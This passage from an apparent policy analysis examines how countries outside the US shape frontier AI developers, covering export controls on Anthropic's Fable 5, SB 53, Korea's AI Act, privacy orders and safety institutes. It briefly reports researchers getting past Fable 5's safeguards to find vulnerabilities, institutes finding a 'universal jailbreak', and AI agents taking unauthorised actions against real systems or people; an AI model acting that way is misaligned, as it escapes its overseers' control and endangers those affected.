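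The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do the same. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

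The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 access to its foreign partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic also promised US agencies computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models for testing. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to prevent another interruption.

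Importing countries had no part in the decision. Britain's AI safety institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. A country can therefore lose access to a model because of a security dispute in Washington, whatever its own rules. GovAI's researchers suggest that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

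The loss was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. The order also hurt American users, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly. An order against a particular country could last longer, because a developer can block accounts by country more easily than by citizenship.

The episode also shows how much more power a home government has than a foreign one. Within three weeks, US officials had a frontier model taken offline and obtained a new safeguard for its users worldwide. The EU's AI Office has comparable powers, but it has not yet used them, and they apply only within the EU.

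### Does California already provide the transparency?

Some American rules may give importing countries part of what they want even if those countries pass no rules of their own. Leicht accepts that the EU's Code makes developers more transparent, but doubts that the gain over SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, justified the effort.

California's SB 53 overlaps considerably with the EU's AI Act. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. They must also send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. SB 53 is clearer on this point than the AI Act, because lawyers still dispute whether the Act applies to internal models.

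The EU has much stronger powers than California to check what developers say. SB 53 gives California no general power to inspect a model or order its withdrawal. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Incident reports under SB 53 go to a Californian office that has no duty to pass them to the EU's AI Office. Congress could also override the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, a year before California passed SB 53, so it could not have relied on the Californian law.

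Leicht's doubt is therefore reasonable when applied to published documents, but it doesn't account for the EU's powers to verify them. Those powers justify the extra effort only if the AI Office uses them. A small country without the staff to evaluate frontier models would gain less from passing a similar law, since it can already read what developers publish for California.

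## What countries smaller than the EU have achieved

Outside the EU, almost no country that imports frontier AI has a law in force that requires developers to make their models safer. The fullest evidence comes from Schwab and colleagues, who compared the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. In June and July 2026, five researchers read the original texts of laws, decrees, guidance, strategies and bills, and classified each provision. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, to test models or check claims about them, and to report serious incidents. They also looked for bans and ways to detect violations. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

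Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of these four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law, and only four of those require anyone to carry out an evaluation. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

Governments have also mostly banned uses of AI rather than abilities. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use and 24 concern an ability. A developer can test for a dangerous ability before release, but a government can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

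These figures describe what the texts require, which can differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, businesses at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. These companies deal with the government regularly, though, and an American laboratory has less reason to treat foreign guidance as an order.

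### South Korea's law and Brazil's bill

South Korea has come closest to the EU. Its AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that this made Korea the first country with formal safety requirements for frontier AI, although the EU's rules for AI models had already applied for almost six months.

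Schwab and colleagues say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty for developers to evaluate their models, but in their chapter on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as one. The abstract is right about Article 30. Its heading in the official translation from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", and Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* describes it as a power to support voluntary certification. Under the article, providers of "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care and hiring, must try to get certified in advance, but they don't have to obtain certification.

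Article 32 of Korea's AI law contains the binding duty for frontier developers. As translated in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), it requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The article does not expressly require developers to test the model, but they could hardly assess a frontier model's risks without doing so. Korea is therefore closer to the EU than the paper's abstract suggests.

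Article 32 applies only if a system meets three conditions: training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. In early 2026, Park found no Korean model that reached it and only a few American ones that probably did, such as recent versions of GPT and Grok, so Korea's safety requirements in effect applied only to foreign companies.

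The Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of several tests. These include total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, and an average of a million daily users in Korea, according to the US International Trade Administration. The representative submits the company's safety results, so the ministry has someone in Korea to deal with.

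The penalties are very small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.3 percent of AI revenue for a company that just meets the 10 billion won threshold. The ministry can inspect a company's records and order it to stop a violation. An order to suspend a popular service could cost the company far more than the fine, but the fine for ignoring such an order is also capped at 30 million won. The ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as a death or a human rights abuse, so it will not be clear before 2027 whether it would confront an American developer.

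American companies lobbied against parts of the law. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. Another association, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry not to require outside certification. Park says Seoul considered such views carefully because of its alliance with the United States, possible trade disputes and its need for American technology. Korean companies and start-ups also complained about the burden, so foreign pressure was only one reason the ministry narrowed the law.

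The ministry left the duties on frontier models almost intact and mainly spared companies that use AI in their own work. In Park's example of hiring software, the ministry's guidelines require the developer to protect the company that uses the software, but that company has no duty under the Act to protect job applicants. Korea gave up rules for local deployers, which it could have enforced fairly easily, and kept rules for foreign developers that it may struggle to enforce. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* calls the result "largely an empty shell". The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported in November that it was still unclear which companies had which duties.

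Brazil's bill 2338 would require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, though it leaves the reporting deadline to regulators. The Senate approved it in December 2024, but it was still in a lower-house committee at the end of July 2026. Brazil's binding rules on generative AI cover narrower subjects, such as the courts' own use of AI and synthetic material in election campaigns. A similar bill in Chile has stalled, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form.

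### Orders from privacy regulators

Privacy regulators have changed the behavior of foreign AI companies more visibly than any of these laws have. They could act without an AI statute because they already had powers over personal data.

| Regulator's order | What the company changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2023: OpenAI must stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT | Added privacy information, a way to opt out of training, and an age check | ChatGPT returned after about four weeks. The regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a Rome court annulled the fine in 2026 |
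| Italy, 2023: the same order for Replika, an American companion chatbot | Added an age check and revised its privacy notice | The regulator still found the age check inadequate and fined the company €5 million in 2025 |
| Brazil, 2024: Meta must stop training AI on Brazilians' posts | Agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and exclude minors' data | The regulator lifted the ban after about two months |
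| Italy, 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, must stop processing Italians' data | Its app disappeared from Italian app stores | DeepSeek denied that Italian authorities had jurisdiction |
| South Korea, 2025: no new downloads of DeepSeek's app | Revised its privacy policy | Downloads resumed about two months later |

Companies have complied even when the possible fine was small. Brazil's data authority threatened Meta with a fine of 50,000 reais a day, roughly $9,000, which is trivial for the company. Meta briefly switched off its generative AI features in Brazil, then negotiated and brought them back. Korea's low fines therefore don't prove that frontier developers will ignore its AI law. Developers may comply to avoid a public conflict with a government, or to keep a market worth far more than the fine.

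Italy's EU membership added to the leverage it had from its own market. Its regulator, the Garante, enforces the EU's data protection law, and European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within weeks of the Italian order, so OpenAI had to consider what the rest of the EU might do. Few countries of Italy's size have that advantage.

All five orders enforced privacy law, including its protections for children. None concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI, and none required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities. The changes they led to were also fairly cheap, since a company can add a form or an age check for one country without training another model. The orders are good evidence that a single country can get a foreign developer to act, but weak evidence that it could impose an expensive safety measure.

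### Why India, Canada and Australia retreated

India briefly tried to control the release of AI models. On 1 March 2024 its technology ministry told online platforms to obtain explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to the public. Start-up founders and investors protested, and the responsible minister soon said start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead. Industry pressure best explains the reversal, and much of it came from people worried about Indian start-ups, not about losing access to American models. India's 2025 guidelines, which Park quotes, say that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" for now.

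Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed mainly because of domestic politics. Companies and civil-society groups criticised the bill during its years in parliament, and it lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. Trump took office two weeks later, so his administration's threats over digital rules came too late to stop the bill, though they may have discouraged a new one.

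Canada's 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, promises to expand the national testing institute but imposes no duties on developers. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government prefers rules for individual sectors because it wants to commercialise AI. The expert also said that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

Australia proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models in September 2024. Business groups objected, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the plan. The government dropped it that December, relying instead on existing laws and a new safety institute. Its stated reasons were mainly economic, which suggests that industry pressure and domestic policy mattered more than pressure from Washington.

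That retreat may be temporary. In November, 김 (2026) reported in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that Australia was now pursuing a law to require risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI, after similar moves by the EU and several American states. If Australia accepts documents that developers already write for those governments, complying with its law would take them little extra work.

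Fear of losing access to models does not seem to have been the main reason any of the three countries retreated. American pressure may have mattered in private, but the public record contains enough other reasons to explain each retreat.

### Safety institutes and voluntary access

Britain has influenced frontier models without giving companies orders. Its AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to get around their safeguards, sometimes before release. Companies choose whether to give the institute access and which models to submit.

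Developers have nevertheless changed safeguards after the British institute's tests. In September 2025 Anthropic said that the institute and its American counterpart had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes.

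These changes matter more for catastrophic risk than anything the privacy regulators obtained, and they can protect users in every country. But the accounts come from the developers, who have an interest in seeming cooperative, and Anthropic's account doesn't separate the British contribution from the American one. The developers also wanted to find these weaknesses, so the cases don't show how a company would respond if the institute asked it to delay a profitable release.

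The British institute attracts developers mainly through its expertise, which a small country would struggle to match. Even skilled evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill. METR and Apollo Research, two private organisations, test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and evaluators in their field complain of inconsistent access and of having only days to do their work. Testing can also cause incidents. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems or people.

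Singapore relies on tools and diplomacy. Its testing framework, AI Verify, describes specific technical attacks that companies can try on their own systems, and a "starter kit" published in 2026 covers applications built on language models. Both are voluntary. In its 2023 AI strategy, the government promised to test frontier models itself. The strategy also calls for rules that are "risk-based, tiered, and adapted for specific vertical sectors", which suits a country that wants to attract AI companies.

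Singapore can also bring together people whose governments distrust each other. In April 2025 it hosted researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on a list of AI safety research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. The list could direct research money and attention to neglected problems, but no developer has to follow it.

Opinions differ on how far such influence can go. Hodes, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared tests, standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. If that happens, a country that designs good tests early could shape what customers everywhere demand.

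Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, is more concerned about dependence. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports his warning that the United States could restrict access to the best models at any time, as it did in June. Ha concludes that Korea must keep building its own models. A government that fears losing access to a model will probably hesitate to threaten the model's developer, even if the law allows it to.

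### African and other Global South positions

Many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America had little part in writing the international rules on AI, as Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji document in a 2026 study that Schwab and colleagues discuss. For example, eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject. Five were Latin American and the others were rich countries, with none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

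Exclusion affects which problems the rules address. For many of these governments, access to computing power, models that handle local languages and training for workers are more pressing than catastrophic risk. They also have reason to worry about safety. Malonza, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that the countries least able to report and analyse AI failures would also find them hardest to absorb.

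Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties for developers in the survey. Both countries' bills would require providers to assess risks and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. Kenya's bill would also create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. Neither bill had passed by the end of July 2026, and neither country had any binding rules on general-purpose models. South Africa had none either, and withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

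Even if the two bills pass, a developer may find it cheaper to leave either country than to comply. Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical response to exclusion, and the economics support the regional part. If three countries like the small one in the earlier hypothetical example shared one set of rules, they would bring the developer 45 million a year against compliance costs of 40 million, so it would earn 5 million by staying.

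The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. It gives members a basis for common rules but does not bind companies, and Kenya and Nigeria are still writing separate laws. To bargain together, governments would have to accept the same tests and documents, agree on who checks them, and keep to the agreement even if a developer offered one of them better terms.
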